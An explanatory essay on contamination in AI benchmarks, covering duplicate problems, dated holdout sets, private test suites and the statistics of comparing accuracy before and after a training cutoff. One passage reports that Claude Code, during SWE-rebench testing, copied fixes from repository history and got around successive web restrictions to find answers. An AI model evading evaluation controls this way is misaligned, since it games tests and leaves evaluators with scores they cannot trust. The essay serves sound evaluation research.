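The argument from dates also fails if an equivalent item appeared earlier, and the competition organisers' originality checks miss some of these. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a web search tool, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems.

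The first AIME problem asked for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora, a question-and-answer site, when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and the answer is 70. A model that had learned the Quora answer would only need to translate the notation and add two numbers.

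Another of the eight is the problem about the divisors of 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly despite faulty working. A similar question, about counting sets with the same least common multiple, had appeared earlier on Mathematics Stack Exchange. The method could therefore have been in a model's training data even if that data ended in 2024, before the exam.

If a model got all eight answers right only because it had memorized them, its AIME score would be 27 points too high. Balunovic and colleagues think the twins didn't affect the overall results, because most of the eight were easy problems that good models would have solved anyway. That is plausible for the strongest models but less so for weak ones. More than eight problems probably have twins, since an outside researcher had to point out two of those found so far.

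The Olmo 3 study described earlier suggests that such twins are common for routine problems. In a version titled *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger and colleagues describe searching about 260 gigabytes of training text for semantic duplicates. They took up to 100 of the closest matches for each benchmark problem and had a second, stronger model recheck the apparent duplicates. The 76% figure for CodeForces depends on how many matches they checked. When they checked only the closest match, they found a duplicate for 28.4% of the problems, and checking more than 100 would probably have raised the figure above 76%.

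These percentages do not measure how often a new problem duplicates an earlier one. The Codeforces problems in the study were already public, so some of the duplicates may be later rewrites of them. But easier problems were more likely to have duplicates, which matters for LiveCodeBench because it took its AtCoder and Codeforces problems from contests for beginners and lower-rated competitors.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how much training on duplicates raises benchmark scores. They trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Some copies were exact and others were semantic duplicates they had generated. The table gives the approximate gains in percentage points.

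| Benchmark | Training copies | Gain on the copied half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning) | Exact or semantic | 20 | 20 |
| MBPP (basic Python) | Exact | 17 | 2 |
| MBPP (basic Python) | Semantic | 9 | 7 |

On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies raised scores on both halves, while training on semantic duplicates barely raised them and in one case lowered them. Training on texts that were similar to MuSR or MBPP items but not duplicates had little effect. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, but training on semantic duplicates of MBPP produced a surprising jump on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises.

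The gains on the uncopied half are a problem for date filters. A new item that resembles older items in the same benchmark would pass the filter, but training on the older items could still raise a model's score on it. SWE-rebench may have this problem. Its creators published their 21,336 tasks partly as training material, and Badertdinov said in his talk that leading AI companies had trained on the dataset. A model may therefore have trained on thousands of tasks from the same pipeline before it is tested on this month's. The size of the effect is hard to guess, because the MuSR result suggests that this training could help a lot and the MBPP result suggests that it might help only a little.

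Repository tasks have a further problem, because a new issue usually concerns old code. The training data may include much of the project even if it doesn't include the fix. In that case, the score measures performance on familiar software, and a company may get worse results on its private code.

Recently dated material can also contain older work. In *SGAnalog*, Li and Ding (2026) built a benchmark from circuits submitted to Tiny Tapeout, a programme for manufacturing small open-source chip designs. They date each circuit by the exact revision sent for manufacture, but warn that an earlier version of the design may already have been public. Designers also resubmit old blocks and copy one another's repositories. Of 425 top-level designs in the collection, only 273 were structurally distinct, although many of the repeats were simple standard parts.

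Questions drawn from research papers can restate known results. A theorem in a March abstract may have appeared in an earlier draft or follow from an older theorem in a way nobody has noted. MathArena's automated check for this is useful, but a language model and one human reviewer will not recognise every old result.

### Answers found during the test

A tester who takes an item from a public source has to assume that its answer is public too. Even an item newer than the training data is useless if the model can look up the answer during the test. This leakage is a particular problem for coding agents, which are models that can run commands and use other software tools.

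The SWE-rebench team restored each project to its state before the fix, but the test environment still contained the project's later history. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the fix in that history and copied it. After the team removed the history, the agent retrieved the original discussion from GitHub. When they restricted its web tool, it reached the same material another way. A test suite cannot detect any of this, because a copied fix passes as easily as an original one. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that agents can find fixes through both the stored history and the network.

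Closed-book conditions prevent the model from looking up the answer. For repository tasks, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that the agent works in a container without network access and that Epoch AI deletes all project history after the date of the original issue. The tester has to install the project's dependencies in advance, since the agent cannot download them.

Tasks that do not need tools are simpler. Li and Ding give the model no tools and reserve a separate "open-book" track for systems with search or repository access. MathArena also withholds tools for ArXivMath, because the answers are in public papers.

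Commercial agents are harder to control because the tester depends on the settings the vendor provides. The SWE-rebench team switches off web search in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no such switch, so the team read its transcripts to confirm that it had not relied on outside searches. Reading transcripts is worthwhile even where a switch exists, because Claude Code easily got around the earlier restrictions.

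Closed-book conditions make the test less realistic, because working programmers and most people who use AI for mathematics look things up all the time. A closed-book score is the right one for contamination research, but it may understate what a model can do when it can search.

### How quickly a dated set runs out

Each new model is trained on later data, so fewer existing test items are new to it. Li and Ding's circuit benchmark has a fixed set of 66 tasks in which the model reads a circuit diagram, and they counted how many were newer than each model's stated training cutoff.

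| Model | Cutoff used | Tasks after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 0 |

The count for Claude Haiku 4.5 may be too high, because its training data runs to July 2025.

A fair comparison between models needs the same items for all of them, so it can only use items newer than the latest training cutoff among the models. GPT-5 has 38 usable tasks when tested alone but only 13 in a comparison with Claude Fable 5, and adding Claude Opus 5 leaves none. At a true accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±27 percentage points with 13 tasks and ±16 with 38. New chip submissions will extend the set, but Li and Ding have to wait for people to design the chips.

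For a model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, a test in early December can draw on about five months of material. Mathematics competitions provide little of it. The four final-answer competitions in MathArena's original 2025 set all take place between February and May. The International Mathematical Olympiad and the IMC, a contest for undergraduates, follow in July, but they have only six and ten problems, and all of them are proofs that need human graders. A few more competitions take place in November and December. By September 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had each scored about 80% on MathArena's Apex set, twelve problems that every model failed when the team selected them in August 2025, but these problems are too old to serve as a holdout test for a model with a mid-2026 cutoff.

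Software tasks are more plentiful. SWE-rebench's spring batch had 110 tasks from about two and a half months, and at that rate five months would give a little over 200. The archive on the Harbor platform holds 860 Python tasks from SWE-rebench, but most tasks in a large archive are soon too old to test the newest models.

Small monthly sets can also look more precise than they are. The SWE-rebench leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 65.3% on the 57 tasks from February 2026, with a standard error of 0.66 points. That figure appears to reflect only the variation between five runs on the same tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar repairs, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of

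√(0.653 × 0.347 / 57) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points. This matters less when two models attempt the same tasks, since a hard batch hurts both. It matters a great deal when someone compares February's score with March's.

### Private test sets

The alternative is to keep the questions secret. A private set does not have to be new, so its owner can make it large and take time over quality. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, mostly works this way.

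Balunovic and colleagues object to private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce the results and the owner may give some companies access and refuse others. They also note that Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions, while their own MathArena experiments on more than 50 models cost about $2,000 in model fees. This comparison somewhat understates MathArena's cost, because the $2,000 excludes development and the competition organisers had already paid for the problems.

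Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, combined the two approaches in a suite of 256 coding tasks, with 179 from four private codebases belonging to his company and 77 from contests held after a fixed date. He recorded the models' cutoffs in June 2026, before any scored run, and set the date 30 days after the latest one. He also used software to confirm which model the provider was serving. One model with a very similar name had a cutoff after the chosen date, so an unnoticed substitution would have invalidated the control.

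Keeping tasks private also makes the suite's flaws harder to examine. About 30 of the private tasks require the model to use internal names exactly, which makes them harder for reasons unrelated to skill. Arjmandi discloses this but did not record which tasks were affected, and because the tasks are private, nobody else can identify them.

A private question also stops being entirely private once a tester sends it to a model that runs on a company's servers. Arjmandi sent all 256 of his tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in August 2026. He kept the reference solutions and hidden tests out of the agents' workspaces, so the providers received the questions and the surrounding code without the official answers. A provider could still, in principle, train a later model on what it received, and an outsider has no way to check. A private set therefore remains safe for any model whose training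 data ended before the set was first used. For later models from the same provider, its safety depends on the provider not having kept the questions for training.

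## Comparing accuracy on items from before and after the cutoff

A benchmark with dated items on both sides of a model's cutoff lets a tester look for contamination as well as avoid it. The tester scores the model separately on the older items, which it may have seen in training, and on the newer ones, which it should not have seen:

before-after gap = accuracy on older items − accuracy on newer items.

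Contamination should make this gap positive, but it can also be positive because newer items are harder, use different wording or concern things the model knows less about. The better studies therefore look for other evidence that exposure caused it.

### The gap and its margin of error

Suppose a model answers a share p₁ of n₁ older items correctly and a share p₂ of n₂ newer ones. The standard error of the gap is

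SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

and the 95% confidence interval is the gap ± 1.96 × SE.

*Puzzling-Bench* has figures for a current model. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 76.7% of puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier and 66.7% of those posted in May and June 2026, after its stated cutoff. The test set holds 163 of the older puzzles and 56 of the newer ones, so

SE = √( 0.767 × 0.233/163 + 0.667 × 0.333/56 ) ≈ 0.071.

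The gap is 10 points, with an interval from about −4 to 24. It could easily be due to chance, but the true effect could also be very large.

A tester can work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. For a gap of size d, with equal numbers of older and newer items, the number on each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, the chance of detecting a gap that exists. When accuracy is near 50%, the term in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes 7.84 × 0.5/0.01 ≈ 390 items on each side of the cutoff. A 20-point gap takes about 100, and a 5-point gap takes nearly 1,600.

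Older items are usually plentiful, and with an unlimited supply of them, a tester needs only half as many new items, or about 200 to detect a 10-point gap. But with 56 new puzzles, no number of old ones would reliably reveal a gap smaller than about 19 points. For a model with a June 2026 cutoff, a little over 200 new SWE-rebench tasks would be available by early December, just about enough to detect a 10-point gap.

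Even that assumes the tasks are independent. Answers to questions from the same contest, document or software project tend to be right or wrong together, so each question adds less information than an independent one would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for "clustered" standard errors that account for this. As a rough guide, if each project contributes m tasks and results within a project have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five tasks per project and a correlation of 0.2, 200 tasks give about as much information as 110 independent ones.

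Because the older and newer questions are different, a tester cannot reduce the noise by comparing results question by question, as one can with two models on the same test.

### Codeforces, Project Euler and GPT-4

Some early gaps were large enough to be clear without a statistical test. In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones. If the dates made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

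Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up on a much larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to June 2023 and Project Euler problems from 2001 to May 2023. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a stated cutoff of September 2021, which left 6,738 Codeforces problems before it and 1,378 after. For Codeforces, the models wrote programs, each scored by the share of the site's test cases it passed. For Project Euler, they had to give the final answer without writing a program to compute it.

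The study's published version, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, gives the raw results for Codeforces. GPT-4's pass rate was 37% before the cutoff and 16% after it, and GPT-3.5's fell from 27% to 13%. With this many problems, the margin of error on GPT-4's 21-point gap is a little over 2 points, so sampling error does not explain the gap. The gap could still exist because the problems from after the cutoff were harder.

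Roberts and colleagues therefore also measured how exposed each problem was likely to be. They searched public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and counted how often each problem's title or ID appeared. This "GitHub presence" is a stand-in for the number of copies in the training data. They then fitted a regression on each side of the cutoff:

ln( p/(1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × log(GitHub presence),

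where p is the probability of passing a test case and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The quantity of interest is the odds ratio exp(β₂), the factor by which the odds change when the log of GitHub presence rises by one and difficulty stays the same. An odds ratio of 1 means that GitHub presence is unrelated to success. The table shows the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Problems | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
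|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| GPT-4 | Project Euler | 1.478 (1.206 to 1.749) | No problem solved |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Project Euler | 1.277 (0.986 to 1.567) | No problem solved |

GPT-4's pass rate on Codeforces problems published before its September 2021 cutoff was higher for problems with more copies on GitHub. There was no such link for newer problems. This is stronger evidence of contamination than a drop in pass rate alone. If the newer problems were simply harder, GPT-4 would pass fewer of them, but the link with GitHub copies would have no particular reason to disappear. If popular problems were easier in some way that the difficulty ratings miss, the link could arise without contamination, but it should then appear on both sides of the cutoff.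 Training on the copies explains why it appears only for the older problems.

The other three rows are less informative. GPT-3.5's intervals on Codeforces before and after the cutoff overlap, so the link between its success and GitHub presence may not have changed at the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have seen more post-cutoff data than GPT-4 did. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer problems, so there were no successes for GitHub presence to predict. The published version adds Google's Code Bison, with an assumed cutoff of February 2023, but there were so few newer problems for this model that its interval after the cutoff was very wide.

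Even for GPT-4, the link between mentions and pass rate on Codeforces is weak. If the logarithm is natural, a hundredfold increase in mentions multiplies the odds of passing by only 1.045^4.6 ≈ 1.22, enough to raise a 37% pass rate to about 42%. Differences in the number of copies therefore explain little of the 21-point gap. Contamination could still be the main cause, because a model may need only one copy, and Codeforces itself publishes contestants' solutions.

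The intervals for Codeforces are probably also too narrow. The regression treats each test case as a separate trial, but a correct program passes all of a problem's test cases, and some problems have more than 500. Newer problems had also had less time to be copied to GitHub when Roberts and colleagues searched in July 2023, so GitHub presence is a slightly different measure for them than for older problems.

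Roberts and colleagues also used chi-squared tests to check whether the newer Codeforces problems had a different mix of topics and difficulty ratings, and found no significant change. However, they seem to have run the tests on proportions instead of counts, which makes almost any change look insignificant. Their statistic for difficulty was 0.073. Multiplying it by the 1,378 newer problems gives about 101, well above the 7.8 needed for significance with four difficulty bands. So the difficulty mix probably did change, and this may account for part of the raw drop. The regression is less affected because it adjusts for difficulty.

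Roberts and colleagues also tested memory directly by giving the models a problem's ID and asking for its title. The results did not support contamination, since the models did no better on problems with many mentions on GitHub. Contamination is still the most likely explanation for much of GPT-4's gap, because the gap is large and the link between accuracy and GitHub presence disappears at the cutoff, but the study cannot show how many of the 21 points it accounts for.

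### Comparing whole datasets

Many benchmarks are released all at once, so their items cannot fall on both sides of a cutoff. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, instead compared whole datasets released before and after the cutoff. They were also looking for a broader problem than exposed test items, which they call task contamination. It occurs when the training data contains many examples of a task, even if none came from the test set. Researchers often use a benchmark to see how well a model handles a task with no examples or only a few, and task contamination makes those results misleading.

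They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. Five models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and the others included LLaMA and BLOOM, whose weights are public. The dataset was released before the model's training data was collected in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, and after in the other 56.

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across datasets, since 60% may be good on one and poor on another. Li and Flanigan instead asked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. If 60% of a dataset's answers are "yes", the baseline is 60%. The models beat this baseline more often on datasets from before their training data was collected, and the difference was statistically significant at the 99% level. On the later datasets, they rarely beat it by a significant margin.

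One objection is that newer datasets might be harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be hard for these models, such as GSM8K. Among the remaining tasks, they found no relationship between a dataset's release year and the performance of language models trained specifically on that task (R² = 0.001). This check is sensible, but it covers only 16 datasets, and a task that is easy after thousands of training examples may still be hard without any.

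The 99% figure is also less reliable than it sounds, because the 192 pairings are not independent. They reuse the same 16 datasets, and some of the models are closely related. For example, Alpaca and Vicuna were both made by training LLaMA further.

A comparison within the GPT-3 series is more persuasive. From davinci-001 to its successor, davinci-002, average performance rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. A general improvement should have raised both. Li and Flanigan conclude that the newer version's extra training was specific to the older datasets, but training on an older style of task, without the datasets themselves, could produce the same pattern.

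Li and Flanigan describe comparison by date as "high recall, but low precision". It will probably catch contamination that raises scores, but many of the gaps it finds will have another cause. It can also miss contamination in datasets released after the cutoff. Later GPT-3 models did notably well on FOMC, a dataset about US monetary policy released after their training data was collected. The dataset's creators had already tested GPT-3 models on it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on those queries.

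### Accuracy month by month

A single before-after comparison does not show when a score fell. If contamination is the cause, the fall should come near the cutoff, and a benchmark with frequent new items can help show whether it did.

In LiveCodeBench, the best-known early example of this comparison, Jain and colleagues had each model write ten programs per problem and measured the share that passed every test. DeepSeek's 33B base model, released around September 2023, scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September. The instruction-tuned version's score also dropped sharply on problems released after August. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its stated cutoff.

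LiveCodeBench had only about 18 LeetCode problems a month (235 over about 13 months), so a monthly score near 50% has a margin of error of about 23 points. A fall from 60% to 0% is still far too large to be chance, but smaller changes are harder to interpret. Mistral's coding model Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. The margin of error on that 8.2-point gap is about 9 points, even if the scores cover all 511 problems in the benchmark and the problems were spread evenly over the year.

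Two comparisons make contamination a convincing explanation for the fall in DeepSeek's LeetCode scores. Its AtCoder scores stayed fairly steady over the same months, with the possible exception of May and June, so it did not do worse on recent problems in general. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall on LeetCode, so LeetCode's problems had probably not become much harder. DeepSeek's researchers also acknowledged that contamination might explain its higher LeetCode scores in July and August.

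In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 721 LeetCode tasks from 2021 to 2025 and asked for solutions to each in Java, Scala, OCaml and Haskell. They divided the tasks into six periods, with one boundary at the start of October 2023, the month of GPT-4o's stated cutoff. Its success rate fell from 52.0% before the cutoff to 32.8% after it in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. In OCaml and Haskell, the rate stayed low and roughly stable.

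Comparing programming languages is a clever way to control for difficulty, because a harder problem should be harder in every language. Lang and colleagues think the results point to contamination, since the web contains far fewer programs in OCaml and Haskell. LeetCode does not even provide starting templates for those two languages, so the researchers wrote their own.

This comparison has limitations, though. About 21% of GPT-4o's programs in both OCaml and Haskell failed to compile, and those errors could hide a change in how well the model solved the problems. The periods average only about 120 tasks each, so if Haskell accuracy had fallen from roughly 27% to 17%, the same proportional drop as Java's, the change would still be within the margin of error. Both Scala figures are below the 38.8% average that Lang and colleagues report for all 721 tasks, so accuracy must have been higher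 in some other period and did not simply hold steady until the cutoff and then drop.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a sudden fall in scores, which they thought contamination might produce, and did not find one. Their benchmark, *InteractBench*, has 322 programming problems in which the solution must obtain hidden information by querying a judging program a limited number of times. For each year Y, they calculated a model's average score on all problems released in Y or later. This average changed gradually with Y for six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

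Their method tends to smooth out a cliff, however, because the sets of problems overlap. Suppose a benchmark has ten years of problems, with the same number each year, and a model scores 60% on the first nine years and 30% on the last. The plotted averages would be:

| Problems included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All ten years | 57% |
| Last five years | 54% |
| Last three years | 50% |
| Last two years | 45% |
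| Last year only | 30% |

Plotting each year separately would show a flat line at 60% and then a 30-point drop. The cumulative version spreads half of that drop over the earlier years. Whole years are also coarse, because a cutoff falls in a particular month. The smooth curves therefore make a very large effect less likely but do not rule out a moderate one.

### Results for newer models

Most recent before-after tests have too few new items to support firm conclusions. *Puzzling-Bench* gives the fullest set of results for current models, comparing their accuracy on puzzles from 2020 or earlier with their accuracy on puzzles from May and June 2026. Three of the nine models have a stated cutoff of June 2026, so the newer puzzles are not a holdout for them.

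| Model | Older puzzles | Newer puzzles | Gap in points | Newer puzzles all postdate the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 8 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% | 8 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 | Yes |
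| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10 | Yes |

All nine models did worse on the newer puzzles, but their results aren't independent, because they attempted the same 56 puzzles and a hard batch would lower every score. Only the gaps for Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 exceed twice their standard error. Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 have the June cutoff, so Sonnet 5's gap is the only one of the three from a valid test. If the six valid tests were independent and no model had a real gap, at least one would show a gap as large as Sonnet 5's about 10% of the time.

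The gaps are also no larger where exposure could explain them. They average about 11 points for the six models with earlier cutoffs and 15 for the other three, which suggests that the newer puzzles were harder. This evidence is weak because a model with a June cutoff may have seen very few puzzles from May and June.

A larger run of Sonnet 5 on 915 older puzzles also suggests that something besides the cutoff affects accuracy. The model solved 52.6% of puzzles from 2020 or earlier but only 43.1% of those from 2021 to 2024. *Puzzling-Bench* treats this drop as a sign of the same downward trend, but all of these puzzles came out before the cutoff. Older puzzles may have more copies online, or the newer ones may be harder.

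A small sample can also hide contamination. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from sources newer than their cutoff as on older ones, and concluded that contamination was unlikely. For GPT-5.4, there were only three such newer questions, so its score on them could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The result is evidence against a large effect across all the models, but it provides almost no evidence about the newest ones.

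Splitting the items by difficulty rules out difficulty as an explanation for a score gap, but it makes already small samples smaller. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) did this with 40 tasks in which AI agents try to rediscover published scientific findings. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on older easy tasks and 42.1 on newer ones, but did better on the newer tasks at medium and high difficulty. With GPT-5, the agent's scores on older and newer easy tasks were nearly identical, at 61.8 and 61.6, but the reported spread of the second figure is zero, which suggests that it may come from a single task. *FIRE-Bench* accurately reports no consistent advantage for older tasks, but the comparison could have detected only a very large one.

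Researchers sometimes read too much into details of a small holdout. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with a July 2024 cutoff on AIME problems. The model solved 58.5% of those from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of the 30 from 2025. The study attributes the drop to the model completing its reasoning less often on the 2025 problems, probably because they were harder or less familiar. When the model did not complete its reasoning, it still answered 6.6% of the older problems correctly but none of the 2025 ones, which the study takes as a sign that it had partly memorised the older answers. But this group included only 19 of the 2025 problems, and even at an unchanged rate of 6.6%, the chance of getting none of them right is 0.934¹⁹ ≈ 27%.

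The choice of comparison can also make a gap look smaller than it is. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models' scores on medical cases from after their cutoffs with their scores on the full set of cases. Of these, 32 did worse on the newer cases, and the largest drop was 3.99%, for Kimi K2. But the full set includes the newer cases. If they make up a share s of it, then

full-set score − newer score = (1 − s) × before-after gap.

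If half the cases were from after the cutoff, a drop of 4 points would mean that accuracy was 8 points lower on those cases than on the earlier ones. *LiveMedBench* attributes the drops to both contamination and out-of-date medical knowledge, but its comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Even a narrow confidence interval for the accuracy gap cannot limit the effect of contamination if the earlier and later items also differ in other ways. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) measured how often GPT-4.1's top five predictions included a correct one. The rate was 74.4% for earlier periods and 72.8% for later ones, a gap of 1.6 points with a confidence interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper notes that this interval does not bound the effect of contamination, because the two sets of periods also differed in the number of papers available and perhaps in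 the difficulty of the topics. If the later topics were easier, for example, that could have hidden an advantage from the model's exposure to the earlier ones.

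## What an uncertain cutoff does to the result

A before-after comparison assumes that the model could have trained on every older item and on none of the newer ones. If the tester has the wrong cutoff, or if the training data thins out over several months instead of stopping on one day, some items are put in the wrong group. A cutoff that is too early shrinks the score gap that would reveal contamination and raises the supposedly uncontaminated score.

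### The arithmetic of a wrong date

Suppose the older and newer items are equally hard, and a model scores c on items it has never seen. Exposure adds d points, on average, to its score on an exposed item. Let a be the exposed share of the items labelled "before" and b the exposed share of those labelled "after". The model then scores c + da on the older items and c + db on the newer ones, so

expected gap = d(a − b)

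error in the clean score = db.

If a = 1 and b = 0, as the tester hopes, the gap equals d and the score on newer items equals c. The table shows some other possibilities when d = 20.

| What happened | a | b | Gap | Clean score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is right and coverage is complete | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Data runs six months into a twelve-month "after" window | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
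| Only half the items from the last six of twelve "before" months are in the data | 0.75 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Post-training used one in ten of the later items | 1 | 0.1 | 18 | 2 |
| Data covers the whole "after" window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

In the six-month case, a model that would score 50% on unseen items scores 70% on the older items and 60% on the newer ones. A reader would conclude that contamination added 10 points to the older-item score and that the model's real score was 60%, when the correct figures are 20 points and 50%. The model would also rank above an uncontaminated model that scored 55%.

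The smaller gap is also harder to detect. With 100 items on each side and accuracy near 50%, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap but only about a 30% chance of detecting a 10-point one. The tester may well find no significant gap and report the inflated 60% as uncontaminated.

Thin coverage just before the cutoff does less harm. It makes contamination look milder than it is, but the newer items are still unseen. It becomes a problem if the tester responds by moving the date back to where the model's knowledge fades, which is roughly what behavioural estimates of a cutoff measure. In the table's example, moving the date back six months leaves six fully exposed months before it. The "after" window grows to 18 months and contains the equivalent of three fully exposed months, so b = 1/6. The gap seems to improve, rising from 15 points to about 17, but the clean score is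 now 3 points too high. The date that gives the largest gap is therefore not always a safe start for a holdout.

Post-training on a few later items barely changes either figure if d stays at 20. The effect could be larger, because post-training data often pairs tasks with their answers, which may help more than a stray copy on a web page. If post-training added 50 points on those items, the clean score would be 5 points too high. The formula also assumes that exposure to one item doesn't help with others, but in the MuSR experiments with Olmo 3 it sometimes did.

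### Margins and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to skip some time after the stated date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, for example, includes a check that uses only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Whether that is enough depends on how far the data really runs. Suppose a source produces 20 items a month, the "after" window is twelve months long, and the training data runs six months into it. With d = 20 again, the results are:

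| Months skipped | Items left | Exposed share | Clean score too high by | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 50% | 10.0 | ±6.3 |
| 1 | 220 | 45% | 9.1 | ±6.6 |
| 3 | 180 | 33% | 6.7 | ±7.3 |
| 6 | 120 | 0% | 0 | ±8.9 |

A one-month margin is enough to handle a cutoff that the developer gives only to the nearest month, but it does very little about a late training stage. The post-training data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, ends eight months after its pre-training data. Skipping six months in this example halves the number of items but widens the margin of error by less than 3 points, which is worthwhile to remove a 10-point bias. It is much less worthwhile for a source that produces only a few items a month.

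Starting the test period at the release date covers any overrun in a fixed version of a model, but it can discard more than a year of items. The formula helps to decide whether a small overlap is tolerable. Monis and colleagues tested OpenAI models on software-packaging tasks spanning 16 weeks, and accepted that about the first week fell before the models' release. If the tasks are spread evenly, b is at most about 0.06. An exposure effect of 10 points would then raise those models' scores by at most about 0.6 of a point, even if OpenAI changed its training data in the last week before release.

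Claude Haiku 4.5's place in the study, by contrast, depends on Anthropic's statement that the training data ended in July 2025. If the data had run until October 1, the release date that Monis and colleagues list, it would have covered 54% of the test period, and the same 10-point effect would have added more than 5 points to the model's score. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced buildable packages for 95.3% of the full set of tasks and GPT-OSS-120B for 89.3%, so exposure could account for most of the difference. The ranking relies on Anthropic's date, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

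To measure the gap itself, a tester can drop items dated close to the cutoff on either side. Removing these items, whose exposure is most doubtful, brings a closer to 1 and b closer to 0. It also shrinks both groups and moves them further apart in time, so any change in difficulty has longer to build up.

### Trying several dates

A tester can also keep all the items and repeat the comparison at several assumed cutoffs. If coverage is complete up to a sharp cutoff, the gap should be largest at the true date. With windows of twelve months on each side and d = 20, an assumed date three months too early or too late gives a gap of 15 points. The early date also makes the clean score 5 points too high, while the late date leaves it correct, so a tester who has to guess should choose a later date.

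*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* includes a test of this kind on LiveCodeBench, using 160 days of problems on each side of six assumed dates. To allow for changes in difficulty, it compares each model's results with those of models with 2025 cutoffs. GPT-4o's relative advantage on older problems was 9 points at its stated cutoff of October 2023 and slightly negative at the five later dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff and 6.9 points a month later. By the formula, setting the date a month late should reduce 9.5 points to about 7.7, which roughly matches the measured 6.9.

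Claude 3.5 Sonnet's largest gap, however, was 12.8 points at December 2024, eight months after its stated cutoff. The data ran out inside that window, and the confidence interval was about five times as wide as the others, so choosing the date with the largest gap would have meant choosing it because of noise. Moving the date can also leave too few items on one side. In a forecasting test of GPT-5.5, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* found results consistent with a December 2025 cutoff at most of the shifted dates, but moving the date 60 days earlier left only 18 questions in the "before" group.

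Trying more dates does not help if all of them fall inside the training period. The cutoff for one Qwen3.5 model is known only as 2026, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tested it on questions from either side of July 2025, all of which could have been in the training data. If exposure raised all the scores equally, a would equal b and the gap would be zero at every date.

Where the cutoff is uncertain but has plausible limits, the tester can report a range. Combining the two formulas gives

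error in the clean score = gap × b/(a − b).

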